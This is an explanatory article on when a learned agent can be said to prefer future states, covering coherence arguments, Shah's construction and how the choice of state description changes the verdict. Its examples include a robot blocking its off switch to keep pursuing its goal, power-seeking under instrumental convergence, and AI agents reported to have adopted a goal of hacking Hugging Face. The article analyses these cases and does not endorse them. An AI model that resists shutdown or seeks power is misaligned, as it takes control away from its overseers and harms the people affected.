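# Attributing preferences over future states to learned agents, and how the description of the world affects the attribution

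## What does it mean to say that a learned agent prefers some future states?

In AI research, a preference over future states is a ranking of the ways the world might be at some later time. Researchers attribute such preferences to AI systems to explain or predict their behavior. For example, they might say that a delivery drone prefers that the parcel be at the door. The attribution is easy to defend when a programmer wrote the goal into the software, but it is harder to defend for a learned agent, a system whose behavior comes from training, because nobody wrote the goal down.

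People do attribute preferences to learned agents. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, a survey for mathematicians, observes that when an AI agent books the wrong flight, even its operator asks what it was trying to do. Levine also mentions that in July 2026 hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking the website Hugging Face, and that this goal came from another AI agent, not a human. Whether such an attribution is true depends on what "prefers" means and on how one describes the states.

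### A robot and two rooms

Suppose a robot is in a flat with a hall and a kitchen, and it starts in the hall. Once a minute it either stays where it is or tries to go to the other room. It succeeds nine times in ten; otherwise its wheels slip and it stays put.

The state is how the world is at one time, which here means which room the robot is in. A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions, such as hall, go, hall, go, kitchen, and a history is the part of a trajectory up to a given time. The robot's policy is the rule that fixes what it does in every situation, including situations that never arise. "In the hall, go; in the kitchen, stay" is a policy. A world model describes how actions change states and how things start. In this example, it includes the slipping wheels and the robot's starting position in the hall.

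A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes, with higher numbers for those the agent prefers. Here the outcome is the robot's location after two minutes, with a utility of 1 for the kitchen and 0 for the hall. The expected utility of a policy is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For the policy just mentioned, it is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, since the robot gets a second try if the first one fails. For a policy of never moving, it is 0. For a policy of going every minute, whatever the room, it is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, because a robot that reaches the kitchen usually leaves it again.

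A theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern justifies the use of numbers. The theorem takes a set of outcomes as given. If someone's preferences between gambles over those outcomes meet four conditions, a utility function exists whose expected value ranks the gambles in the same order, and it is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) explains the conditions with food. The person must prefer one of any two gambles or be indifferent between them, and the preferences must not run in a circle. Someone who prefers an apple to a banana must also prefer a gamble between an apple and chocolate to a gamble between a banana and chocolate, if the chance of chocolate is the same in both. For any three items, some gamble between the best and the worst must be exactly as good as the middle one.

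It also doesn't settle how to tell one state from another. "Hall or kitchen" leaves out the battery level, the wear on the wheels and the position of every speck of dust. A description sorts fully detailed states into classes and counts the states in each class as the same. One description is finer than another if it draws all the other's distinctions and more, so "room and battery level" is finer than "room", and "room" is coarser. Standard models take the description as given, prior to and independent of any evaluation. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) disputes this as an account of cognitive agents and treats goals and representations of states as interdependent.

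### Three readings of "prefers"

If the robot ends up in the kitchen day after day, an observer who says it prefers the kitchen may only be summarizing its choices. Economists call this reading revealed preference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 to define preference through choice, without referring to mental states. In the simplest version, an agent counts X as at least as good as Y if it chooses X from some set of options that also contains Y. In *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, Dietrich and List (2012) call the general view that preferences only re-describe behaviour "behaviourism". They defend the opposite view, mentalism, which holds that preferences are as real as electrons.

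Revealed preference is attractive for AI because it doesn't require looking inside the system. But an observer still has to decide how to describe the options. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, a polite dinner guest turns down the last apple in the basket, but takes the apple when there is also an orange. These choices look inconsistent if the options are "apple", "orange" and "nothing", but not if "taking the last piece of fruit" counts as a separate option. Beliefs raise a similar problem, since the robot might enter the kitchen only because a faulty map shows a charger there. *In defence of revealed preference theory* (Thoma, 2020) argues that an economist who infers preferences from choices must accept a limited mentalism about which options the agent is choosing between, but can still treat the preference itself as behavioural.

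Steven Byrnes, a researcher in AI safety, uses "preference" to mean a part of the agent's algorithm. The agent he describes is a planner, which considers possible courses of action and picks one based on its preferences. Its behaviour is at most evidence of those preferences. The robot prefers the kitchen in this sense if its computation scores some plans higher because they end in the kitchen. A robot that training has only taught to roll through the doorway does not have this preference, even if it reliably reaches the kitchen.

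This is a stronger claim, and for a learned agent it is harder to check, because training does not produce a component labeled "preferences". The training signal is also a poor guide. Reinforcement learning, the dominant method for training AI agents, scores actions with a numerical reward, but Levine notes that the trained agent often does not want reward, especially when conditions after training differ from those during it.

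The philosopher Daniel Dennett does not require a preference to be a separate component inside the agent, but he does require it to be more than a summary of the agent's behaviour. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes a way of predicting behaviour called the intentional stance. One treats a thing as a rational agent, works out what beliefs and desires it ought to have given its place in the world, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to further those desires. Dennett holds that anything whose behaviour can be predicted this way, reliably and in quantity, has beliefs and desires in the full sense. A chess computer qualifies, because an opponent who knows nothing about its code can predict that it will not take a knight if doing so would later lose it a rook. The lectern in Dennett's lecture room does not qualify. One can say that it stays where it is because it wants to be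 at the centre of the civilised world, but everyone already knew it would stay there and chose the desire to fit. Dennett holds that people are free to adopt the stance or not, but that whether it succeeds is an objective matter.

Even if an interpretation has predicted an AI system's behaviour well so far, it may be a weak basis for forecasts in circumstances that nobody has yet observed. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, discusses one reply, which is to require that the interpretation also hold in new kinds of situation. To meet that requirement, the interpretation should mirror the causes of the behaviour as closely as possible, which means making further assumptions about the agent's architecture and training. Dennett's reading then begins to approach Byrnes's.

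### Future states and everything else

On any of these readings, we can also ask what the preference is about. Byrnes distinguishes preferences over future states from all other preferences. An agent with preferences over future states chooses between courses of action by how the world will be after the action ends, and in the central cases long after. Other preferences can depend on anything, including what happens during the action.

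Byrnes illustrates the division with a restaurant customer from an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, another writer on AI safety. The customer pays a cent to swap a pineapple pizza for a mushroom one, then another cent to swap back, and so on without end. Yudkowsky presents this as self-defeating, since the customer keeps returning to the same pizza with less money. Byrnes points out that this assumes the customer cares which pizza he ends up eating. Perhaps he has no view about pizza and enjoys making the waiter run back and forth, in which case he is getting what he wants for a cent a swap. His behaviour is the same in both cases, so an observer has to decide what his preferences are about before calling him inconsistent.

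The same division separates two goals that a designer might easily confuse. A plan that takes power from people and later returns it would satisfy "humans will eventually be in control", which concerns a future state. The plan would fail "humans will remain in control", which does not concern a future state, even though people end up in control. Byrnes adds that an agent can have both kinds of preference at once, as people do.

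In Levine's formulation, the agent receives only noisy observations of the state. Its world model consists of the probability of each observation in each state and a rule for how actions change states. Its belief is a probability distribution over the present state, which it updates by Bayes's rule as observations arrive. Its goal is a utility function over whole trajectories, and it adopts the policy with the highest expected utility under its own world model.

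Levine also describes a second tradition, from theoretical neuroscience, in which a goal is a probability distribution over the observations the agent would like to receive. For example, a creature that assigns almost all the probability to a body temperature of 37°C finds cold surprising and puts on a coat. The sum of the log probabilities over time serves as a utility function, so the two traditions can largely be translated into each other, although in the second, gaining information also has direct value.

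Other authors attach preferences to other objects. Bowling and colleagues rank histories of observations and actions. The environment limits which histories can occur but plays no part in the ranking. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, assigns utility to the final outcomes of a decision tree. In the restaurant example, a utility function over trajectories can reward the waiter's running directly, whereas one over final states can reward it only if the running changes the final state.

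### The definition of a future-state maximiser

The narrower notion is that of an agent whose utility function depends only on the state at one later time. To state it exactly, fix

- a description f, which assigns every fully detailed state s to a class f(s);
- a later time T;
- the set of policies available to the agent;
- a world model, from which each policy's probabilities for the state at T follow.

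The agent is a future-state maximiser, relative to these choices, if some non-constant utility function u over the classes makes its policy π at least as good as every available alternative π′:

E[u(f(s_T)) | π] ≥ E[u(f(s_T)) | π′]

Here s_T is the state at time T, and E is the expected value under the world model.

In the robot example there are only two classes, so every non-constant u ranks one room above the other. A policy therefore meets the definition exactly when it makes the probability of being in the kitchen at T as high or as low as possible. If the robot starts in the hall two minutes before T, that probability can be anywhere from 0 to 0.99. The kitchen-seeking robot reaches 0.99 and qualifies. The robot that goes every minute fails because its probability is 0.18, which is neither the highest nor the lowest possible.

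The robot that never moves has probability 0 of ending up in the kitchen, so it qualifies as a maximiser of being in the hall. It resembles Dennett's example of a lectern, which can be described as wanting to stay where it is. The robot qualifies only because the world model always starts it in the hall. If a coin toss decides the starting room, the best policy for reaching the kitchen succeeds with probability 0.995, and the best policy for avoiding it still ends there with probability 0.005. The immobile robot now ends up in the kitchen with probability 0.5 and no longer qualifies, while the kitchen-seeker still does.

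Each clause prevents the claim from being empty or ambiguous in some way. The claim needs f because "state" has no definite meaning without it, and u must give the same value to any two states that f puts in the same class. Fixing T makes the preference about a state rather than the route to it, and prevents an observer from choosing the time afterwards to fit the behaviour. The comparison includes only available policies, so the robot doesn't fail because of alternatives that are impossible for it, such as teleporting.

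An attribution of preferences needs to specify a world model because the agent's may differ from the observer's. Levine imagines a pizza drone whose map mislabels a highway as the delivery address. The drone maximises delivery according to its map, but on the real streets it sets the pizza down in traffic.

The function u must be non-constant because all policies tie under a constant function, so everything would qualify. Tarsney calls such functions uniform, and an agent with one effectively has no final goals. But this requirement is only a minimum. If the description includes tomorrow's weather and u depends only on that, all the robot's policies still tie, because the robot can't affect the weather. We learn something about the agent from an attribution only if at least two available policies have different expected values under u.

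The definition requires only that *some* u fit the agent's whole policy, which goes beyond any finite list of observed choices. It doesn't restrict the mechanism, so a robot can meet it without planning anything. We need further evidence to say that a future-state maximiser has a preference in Byrnes's sense or in Dennett's. Because u is unrestricted, the attribution also depends heavily on f, and if f describes the world finely enough, every behaviour maximises some u.

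The attribution matters because well-known predictions about advanced AI start from it. If someone switches the robot off after one minute, its chance of being in the kitchen at T falls from 0.99 to 0.9. If it could block the switch without losing utility in some other way, the policy that maximises its utility would include doing so. Tarsney reviews the general version of this reasoning, instrumental convergence, which holds that staying in operation and acquiring resources help with almost any final goal. He finds some truth in it but doubts that it predicts much. Gallow and Thorstad, whom he cites as sceptics, question whether the existing arguments establish a general drive for power at all.

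Byrnes argues that an agent acting optimally on preferences about the world in ten years' time would almost certainly seek power, even if nobody knew which future it preferred. He does not expect power-seeking from an agent whose preferences concern only what it is doing at the moment.

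## Can any behaviour be described as maximising something?

Any policy maximises some utility function if the function can depend on the whole trajectory, including the agent's own actions. The proof takes only a few lines, but the result's importance for AI is more controversial. People who claim that advanced systems will maximise expected utility usually cite the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem.

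### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The theorem's four conditions, illustrated earlier with apples and chocolate, are known as axioms. In symbols, a gamble L gives each outcome xᵢ a probability pᵢ, and L ≽ M means that the agent finds L at least as good as M:

- Completeness: for any gambles L and M, either L ≽ M or M ≽ L, or both.
- Transitivity: if L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N.
- Independence: for any N and any p above 0 and up to 1, L ≽ M exactly when pL + (1 − p)N ≽ pM + (1 − p)N.
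- Continuity: if L ≽ M and M ≽ N, some mixture pL + (1 − p)N is exactly as good as M.

The axioms guarantee a utility function u for which L ≽ M exactly when Σ pᵢu(xᵢ) ≥ Σ qᵢu(xᵢ), where pᵢ and qᵢ are the probabilities of outcome xᵢ under L and M.

Ten outcomes form 45 pairs and infinitely many gambles, but ten numbers, one for each outcome, are enough to work out what the agent would choose in every case. The theorem doesn't restrict the ten numbers, so it doesn't imply that an agent prefers more money to less, or survival to destruction.

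The theorem takes the outcomes as given, so an outcome for the robot in the flat could be the room it ends up in or its complete trajectory, including every turn of its wheels. Whether the axioms exclude any behaviour depends on how finely we divide outcomes, a question the philosophers James Dreier and John Broome have both written about.

### Why capable agents might look coherent

Yudkowsky argues that "sufficiently optimised agents appear coherent", meaning that their choices will look to us as if they maximise some expected utility. An incoherent agent can be caught in a money pump, where it loses money for nothing, like the restaurant customer if he cares about pizza and not about the waiter's running. The agent's strategy is then dominated, meaning some alternative never does worse and does better in at least one situation.

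Whatever optimises the agent, whether a training process, a designer or the agent itself, will tend to detect such losses and remove their causes. People are also unlikely to notice any that remain in a much more intelligent agent, because the agent could have noticed them too. Yudkowsky allows for exceptions, such as a system that gets its power from running fixed algorithms with vast computing capacity and cannot modify itself. He has given a 75% probability that an AI powerful enough to matter for human survival will have undergone strong, general optimisation.

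*There are no coherence theorems* (2023) disputes the link between the axioms and the losses. For about fifteen years, writers on AI safety had referred to theorems supposedly showing that an agent that doesn't maximise expected utility is liable to follow dominated strategies. The essay argues that no such theorems exist. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem isn't one, because it assumes the axioms and doesn't mention losses. Money pumps offer a separate argument for the axioms, but the money-pump argument for transitivity assumes completeness, and the essay argues that the one for completeness is unconvincing for artificial agents.

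### Shah's construction

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, makes a different objection in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018). He grants that a superintelligent agent will look like an expected utility maximiser, but argues that this is uninformative because every agent looks like one.

Suppose an observer knows the agent's policy π, and so knows which action π(h) the agent would take after any history h. The observer can then define a utility function over trajectories that assigns 1 to a trajectory if every action in it is the one π prescribes for the history up to that point, and 0 otherwise.

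An agent that follows π always produces a trajectory with utility 1, so its expected utility is 1, the highest possible. Any policy that departs from π in a situation that might arise has a lower expected utility. This is true under every world model, because the agent can follow π whatever the world does. For example, the robot that goes to the other room every minute doesn't maximise its chance of being in either room, but it still scores 1 on the function built from its policy.

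The function must be all-or-nothing. Shah gives the agent one point for each step at which it follows π, which works if no action can end the run early. But suppose a run lasts up to ten steps, and π is to press the off switch at step one and twitch at any later step. Following π earns one point and ends the run, whereas ignoring π at step one and following it afterwards earns nine. So π doesn't maximise total points, although it does maximise the all-or-nothing function.

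The construction also requires π to prescribe a single action for each history. Suppose a robot moves left or right each second according to the toss of a fair coin, and utility depends only on its movements. Every sequence of movements has some chance of occurring, so the robot maximises expected utility only if all sequences have the same utility. If the history also includes how the coin landed before each movement, the policy is "left on heads, right on tails". This prescribes one action for each history, so the construction works again.

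Shah's main example is a robot that constantly twitches. Suppose it twitches left or right once a second for three seconds, so there are eight possible sequences, and its policy is left, right, right. The construction assigns a utility of 1 to that sequence and 0 to the other seven. Nobody can exploit this robot, but it is hard to see it as having preferences in the ordinary sense.

Shah's robot differs from one that tries to twitch as much as possible. Over an hour, the second robot could twitch 3,600 times, but only 600 if someone unplugs it after ten minutes, so it has a reason to prevent the unplugging and perhaps to acquire spare parts. Shah's robot has no such reason. If its policy is to keep twitching while someone reaches for the plug, the trajectory in which it does so and then stops working is worth 1, the same as if nobody had come.

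Shah concludes that an agent can maximise expected utility without being goal-directed, a term he leaves to intuition. Even a very intelligent agent need not be goal-directed, since it might contain an accurate model of the future that has no effect on its actions. He also argues that the usual warning, that a slightly wrong utility function leads to catastrophe, applies only to a narrow class of utility functions. For example, if a function assigns 1 to some trajectories and 0 to others, mistakenly assigning 1 to a trajectory in which Shah needlessly stubs his toe makes the function slightly wrong but not catastrophic.

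Shah's conclusion is compatible with other reasons to expect agents to have goals. People may be especially likely to build goal-directed agents, and Shah expects an agent that maximises an explicitly represented utility function to be goal-directed in most cases, because such a function must be fairly simple. These claims are about how people build agents and what the agents contain, and the theorem supports neither.

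### States or trajectories

In 2019, Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, examined whether Yudkowsky's claim would hold under a better definition of coherence. The axioms concern an agent's preferences at one moment between gambles with known probabilities, and most of those preferences are hypothetical because only one outcome occurs. Yudkowsky's claim is about the observed actions, over time, of an agent that is unsure about the world. To connect the axioms to the claim, one has to specify what the agent's preferences are about, and Ngo considered states and trajectories.

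If preferences are over trajectories, no behaviour is incoherent, because some ranking puts whichever trajectory occurred at the top. An agent that pays to travel in a circle may prefer trajectories that include round trips. Wei Dai, a commenter on Ngo's essay, suggested grouping together trajectories that no optimisation process is likely to distinguish. This makes the claim that an agent is coherent substantive again, but it requires a choice of groups.

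If the preferences are about states, regardless of what came before, the circular traveller is incoherent, as Yudkowsky intends. But this definition leaves out goals that people have. Someone may want to write a book that at least one person reads every year for the next thousand years. The state of the world may never contain enough information to tell whether this has happened, because earlier readings may have left no record. Shah suggested to Ngo the similar case of a musician who wants to play a great song in full and would not be satisfied to play the last note while falsely believing that he had played the rest. Ngo adds that people care about trajectories if they think some acts are wrong whatever the results, and that almost everyone thinks this way to some extent.

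An intermediate option is a utility function that depends on the states at many future times but not directly on actions. Such a function can represent the author's goal, because it can depend on whether there is a reader in each year. One commenter on a later debate argued that the usual reasoning about coherence still holds for such a function, and fails only if the agent cares more about its immediate actions than about anything they cause. How much behaviour the function excludes depends on how much information the states contain about the agent's actions.

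### Indifference and unknown beliefs

Ngo found two further ways for almost any behaviour to count as coherent, even when preferences are about states. One is indifference, since an agent that finds all outcomes equally good can reasonably do anything.

The definition of a future-state maximiser requires a non-constant utility function, which rules out the extreme case where every behaviour counts as maximising, but the function can still be nearly constant. In a house with ten rooms, let u be 0 for the cellar and 1 for the other nine. Any robot that is certain to be outside the cellar at the chosen time maximises u, whether it patrols the house, stands in a cupboard or follows people around. Ngo considered excluding preferences with too much indifference, but "too much" is a matter of judgement. A technical reply is that ties between the best trajectories have probability zero if we draw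 utility functions at random from a continuous distribution. But this reply assumes that ties are implausible for real agents, which may well be indifferent to most of what happens.

The other difficulty is that an observer rarely knows what the agent believes. We can only expect an agent with incomplete information to take the action that is best given its beliefs, which may not be the action that is in fact best. Suppose the robot never leaves the hall. An observer can claim that the robot wants to be in the kitchen but believes that the floor will carry it there if it waits. If the robot has waited an hour, the observer can add that it expected from the start to wait two hours. No finite period of observation can refute this kind of explanation, since the observer can always claim that the robot initially expected the floor to move later. We can require the initial beliefs to be reasonable,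 but there is no agreement on what that means.

The claim that optimised agents appear coherent needs the qualifications that the outcomes are ones humans consider important, that the agent is not indifferent too often, and that its initial beliefs are reasonable. The theorem includes none of these restrictions. Ngo therefore recommended that people stop using formal coherence to predict behaviour and talk instead about goal-directedness, which is openly subjective.

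### What the full policy adds

Critics of these arguments point out that a full policy contains more information than a single run. The robot that goes to the other room every minute has a 9% chance of slipping on its first attempt and reaching the kitchen on its second. In that run it behaves exactly as the kitchen-seeking robot would, so an observer who sees nothing else cannot tell them apart. If the first attempt had succeeded, however, it would have left the kitchen again, while the kitchen-seeking robot would have stayed. An observer who knows this can tell that only the kitchen-seeking robot maximises its chance of being in the kitchen.

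Shah has accepted that counterfactual choices make the claim that an agent maximises expected utility meaningful, though he denies that this shows AI to be dangerous. But counterfactual choices help only if we also restrict the outcomes that utility can depend on. Shah's construction already uses the agent's full policy, so information about the policy can't refute it as long as utility may depend on the whole trajectory. In the kitchen example, counterfactual choices are useful because the outcomes are restricted to two rooms.

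A sensible restriction is often easy to find for a particular system. One critic gives the example of a bacterium swimming in search of food. If we assume that it doesn't value any particular way of using its limited resources, a coherence theorem leads to predictions about its movements that could turn out to be false. Shah agrees about such cases, but objects to arguments that assume only that a system is intelligent.

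### Preferences inside the agent

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, accepts that any behaviour is consistent with some utility function, but argues that coherence can still make some kinds of behaviour more likely than others. She adds that coherence concerns the preferences and beliefs an agent actually has, so finding a utility function that fits the agent's behaviour does not show that those preferences and beliefs are coherent.

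In one of her examples, an assistant program buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 and has lost the mornings that the upgrade was for. An observer could say that the assistant likes agreeing to offers. But suppose it chooses based on preferences for good memberships and for saving money, and weighs the two differently from one offer to the next. Then by its own standards it is giving away money for nothing, which is a reason for it to change. Its makers may have the same reason to change it, and it may lose out to more consistent competitors.

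Grace defends the idea of internal preferences with an example of two parked cars. The couple in one car are happy to sit there, while the couple in the other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. Both cars are stationary, but we expect the second to drive off once the couple in it settle their argument.

Grace expects this kind of pressure to make agents more goal-directed on average. An agent that is willing to trade anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one will probably settle on a rate of about twelve. It is much less likely to start wanting one exact sequence of trades. Agents with settled preferences also waste less effort working against themselves. Grace calls these hypotheses plausible and says that nobody knows how strong the pressure is. Humans still make some incoherent choices between gambles after hundreds of thousands of years.

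Her argument requires the agent to have preferences in something like Byrnes's sense. In *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, the research organisation AI Impacts notes that the arguments apply only to creatures with preferences that their own choices might thwart. A robot whose motors follow a list of random numbers has no such preferences, so it has no reason to change. For a learned agent, someone has to find out whether it has them, and Grace's criterion for this depends partly on behaviour. She suggests in a footnote that an internal process may count as a preference if it tends to produce actions that favour certain outcomes across a range of circumstances. An observer who applies this criterion still has to decide which outcomes to distinguish.

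### When the maximiser model is useful

In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019), Ronny Fernandez agrees that some utility function always fits a system's behaviour, but argues that what matters is whether treating the system as a maximiser is the best way to predict it. It usually is for a chess program, as in Dennett's example, because working out the next move by hand from the source code would take far longer.

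The maximiser model doesn't help predict what the twitching robot will do. Fernandez compares two programs that predict the robot's behaviour. One prints "twitch" over and over. The other models the whole world, computes the consequences of each possible movement and selects the one that maximises a utility function built to favour twitching. The second program is longer and predicts no better. Nobody could have used Shah's function to predict the robot's behaviour in advance either, because they would have to know what the robot will do to write the function down. Treating Dennett's lectern as an agent doesn't help predict its behaviour, for much the same reason.

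Fernandez acknowledges that usefulness depends on the observer's abilities and purposes. Program length depends on the programming language, though changing the language shifts the comparison by at most a fixed amount. Shah argues in a comment on the post that too many systems pass the test for it to support conclusions about danger. Many people without technical knowledge have no better model of a laptop than that it is pursuing some goal, but they need not worry that it will take over the world. One reply is that the danger depends on how powerful an optimiser the best model describes, so a mouse can be goal-directed and harmless.

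Another commenter doubted that the test would help with the AI designs people most want to assess. To find out whether the maximiser model predicts a new system well, one has to work out how the system behaves, and anyone who has done that can check directly whether it deceives people. The test is therefore most helpful when observers have seen enough of a system's behaviour to choose a model and need to predict the rest.

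### Does training remove odd preferences?

Yudkowsky returned to the dispute in 2026, arguing in a comment on Shah's post that the objection misses what the original argument was about. An agent might in principle have an overwhelming preference for trajectories in which it trades apples, bananas and cherries in a circle. But reinforcement learning in almost any environment that grades later outcomes will give low scores to strategies that go in circles, and so will remove such preferences. Natural selection has done the same to animals, which in most of daily life behave as if they had ranked desires. He cited the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face as evidence, arguing that agents with arbitrary preferences about each local decision would have been too incoherent to carry it out.

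A reply in the same thread divided the case for danger into two premises: that the agent cares about outcomes, and that a highly competent agent that cares about outcomes will seek power and resources. Coherence is relevant to the second premise but cannot establish the first. An agent might want to avoid all planning and act at random from moment to moment, and it would satisfy that desire perfectly without gaining power. The commenter agreed that training can support the first premise, and that developers already train systems this way by rewarding answers and results that a computer can check. He also expects powerful future AI to care almost exclusively about outcomes. But he regards this as a prediction about what developers will do and what their methods will produce, which needs its own evidence.

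Part of the remaining disagreement was about words. Another participant objected that "coherence arguments" had always covered a wide range of reasoning, including Yudkowsky's point about training. Separating the premises matters whatever they are called, because evidence for one isn't evidence for the other. Shah's function fits a trained policy as well as any other, but training might produce policies that also maximise a utility function over a few broad outcomes, which most policies do not.

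The commenter who separated the premises gave the example of a pretend stock market in a school. The pupils don't care how much play money they end up with, but they enjoy making the prices match their favourite silly numbers. Anyone who did want play money would find easy profits everywhere. The other participant replied that these pupils would soon run out of money, and more coherent traders would then set the prices. Like the market, training removes agents that score badly, but it removes only the habits that lower the score.

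## How does the choice of state description change the verdict?

Ngo's example of circular choices is a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco. The three cities come from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, credits him with the remark that someone with circular preferences among them will waste a lot of time on taxi rides.

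If the state description includes only the current city, each leg of the trip shows a preference for the next city over the current one. A utility function would need u(San Jose) > u(San Francisco), u(Berkeley) > u(San Jose) and u(San Francisco) > u(Berkeley), but no three numbers satisfy all of these.

Now suppose the state includes both the city and the traveller's money. If he starts in San Francisco with $150, he reaches San Jose with $100, Berkeley with $50 and San Francisco again with nothing. These are four different states, and a function that assigns them 1, 2, 3 and 4 makes every leg an improvement. More laps wouldn't produce a contradiction either, because he would have a different amount of money each time he passed through a city.

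This function ranks being in San Francisco with no money above being there with $150. To rule it out, we have to assume that more money is better in any given city. The contradiction then returns, because the three legs together require the opposite. The assumption comes from the example, where Ngo says the money stands for anything the traveller values, and not from the axioms.

Adding the time of the week to the state also removes the contradiction, and is less strange. *Consistencies as meta preferences* points out that the circuit makes sense for someone who lives in Berkeley, works in San Francisco and likes to spend weekends in San Jose.

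Nobody ever returns to exactly the same state. Ngo notes that the traveller comes home a little older, perhaps sunburned, with new memories and the sun in a different place. So no series of actual choices can prove that his preferences over fully detailed states are circular. In practice we ignore such details. If someone refuses an ice cream and accepts it a second later, we call that inconsistent, even though they end up with both an ice cream and a memory of refusing one. The axioms allow an agent to care enormously about that memory. Ngo adds that small differences in memory sometimes should matter, because even a few bits of information gained by exploring can be very useful.

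### Two rooms and eight policies

In a small enough case, we can count how many policies pass under each description. The case below is invented, and the counts follow from its set-up.

A robot starts in room 0 of a two-room flat. It makes two choices, each time either staying where it is or switching rooms. This time, its wheels never slip. Its policy specifies a first choice, a second choice if it is then in room 0, and a second choice if it is then in room 1. Each choice has two options, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 policies.

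A policy passes if some utility function over final states makes each of its three choices the best available in its situation. For now, the function must give different values to different final states. The three choices include the one in the room that the robot's first move avoids. If we left that choice out, all eight policies would pass, since the robot always ends up in some room and we could say that it wanted to be there. The earlier definition of a future-state maximiser would also test that choice if the first move had a small chance of misfiring, because the choices in both rooms would then affect expected utility.

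Suppose the final state is the room the robot ends up in. If room 0 is better, the robot must stay when it is in room 0 and switch when it is in room 1. Its first choice doesn't matter, because it can reach room 0 either way, so two policies pass. Two more pass if room 1 is better, which makes 4 of 8.

Next, suppose the state is the number on a doorway counter that records how many times the robot has switched rooms. The final number is 0, 1 or 2, so there are six possible rankings. The two rankings that put 1 first select the same two policies, which reach 1 by different routes. The other four rankings each select a different single policy, so 6 of the 8 policies pass.

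If the state is the full history, the four possible final states are 0-0-0, 0-0-1, 0-1-0 and 0-1-1. They can be ranked in 24 ways, and each of the 8 policies is optimal under exactly three of those rankings, so all 8 pass.

| First choice | Second choice in room 0 | Second choice in room 1 | Rooms | Number of switches | Full histories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| stay | stay | stay | fails | passes | passes |
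| stay | stay | switch | passes | passes | passes |
| stay | switch | stay | passes | passes | passes |
| stay | switch | switch | fails | fails | passes |
| switch | stay | stay | fails | fails | passes |
| switch | stay | switch | passes | passes | passes |
| switch | switch | stay | passes | passes | passes |
| switch | switch | switch | fails | passes | passes |

The four policies that fail under the room description make the same second choice in both rooms. A robot that stays whichever room it is in ends up in room 0 when it could have reached room 1, and in room 1 when it could have reached room 0. The same is true of a robot that switches whichever room it is in.

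With the counter, two of these four pass. The robot that always stays minimizes the number of switches, and the robot that always switches, like the one that went to the other room every minute, maximizes it.

The other two still fail. One switches rooms first and then stays in whichever room it is in. It ranks 0 above 1, because it stays when the counter shows 0, but its first move rules out finishing on 0. The other stays first and then switches, whichever room it is in. It ranks 2 above 1, because it switches when the counter shows 1, but it finishes on 1 when it could have finished on 2.

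Full histories remove these conflicts because each second choice is between a different pair of final states. In room 0 the robot chooses between 0-0-0 and 0-0-1, and in room 1 between 0-1-0 and 0-1-1. Every policy passes, as we would expect from Shah's construction. At the other extreme, a description with a single class allows only constant utility functions, so no policy passes.

### Ties and degrees

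These counts also depend on how we treat ties. One of the two rules that Wentworth (2024) considers in *Coherence of Caches and Agents* lets the agent do anything when its options are equally good, and excludes only the utility function that gives everything the same value. Under this rule, all eight policies pass when the state is described by the counter. For example, the robot that switches first and then stays might value counter readings of 0 and 1 equally and 2 less. When the state is described by the room, four policies still pass.

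Wentworth's other rule makes the agent choose at random between tied options, so an agent that never randomises can't have faced a tie. The number of policies that pass then falls to four under the counter description and to zero under the room description. The robot can still reach whichever room it prefers after either first move, so under this rule it would have to choose its first move at random. With full histories, all eight policies pass under either rule.

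Since a yes-or-no verdict is this sensitive, a graded measure of fit may seem better. *Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments* (Xu, Ngo and Soto, 2024) starts from the fact that every policy is optimal for some reward function over states and actions. It compares drawing a policy at random from all policies with drawing a reward function at random and then picking a policy that is optimal for it. A policy's coherence is its probability under the second method divided by its probability under the first, so it is high for policies that are optimal for many reward functions.

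We can apply the same recipe to random rankings of final states in the two-room case. Drawing a policy directly gives each one a probability of 1/8. Drawing a ranking instead gives each passing policy a probability of 1/4 under the room description, and so a coherence of 2. With the counter, the probability is 1/6 and the coherence is 4/3. With full histories, every policy has a coherence of 1, so we can't use the measure to distinguish between them.

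Xu and colleagues generated 10,000 small worlds, each with ten states and four actions, in which the agent could always stay where it was. They trained a classifier to distinguish policies that were optimal for some random reward function from policies chosen at random. The most useful feature was the number of states in which the policy stayed put forever, which was usually lower for the optimal policies. This feature also depends on the state description. If the state includes the time on a clock, no action ever leads back to the same state, so the count is zero for every policy.

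### Finer descriptions

In the two-room case, every policy that passes under the room description also passes with the counter and with full histories. More generally, an agent that is a future-state maximiser relative to one description is also one relative to every finer description, provided we allow ties and keep the world model, the time T and the set of available policies fixed.

To prove it, let f be the original description and g a finer one. Since g draws all of f's distinctions, the class g(s) determines the class f(s), so there is a function h with f(s) = h(g(s)) for every fully detailed state s. Let u be a non-constant utility function over f's classes for which the policy π is optimal. Define a utility function over g's classes by v(c) = u(h(c)). Then v(g(s)) = u(f(s)) for every s, and so for every available policy π′

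E[v(g(s_T)) | π′] = E[u(f(s_T)) | π′]

Every policy has the same expected utility as before, so π is still at least as good as the alternatives. Because u is non-constant, v is too.

The new utility function ignores the new distinctions. If a robot maximises its chance of being in the kitchen, it still does so after we add the battery level to the description, as long as we give "kitchen, full battery" and "kitchen, flat battery" the same value. The converse is false, because a utility function fits the robot that always switches when the description includes the counter, but not when it includes only the room. So an observer who has shown that no utility function fits under a detailed description doesn't need to try the coarser ones.

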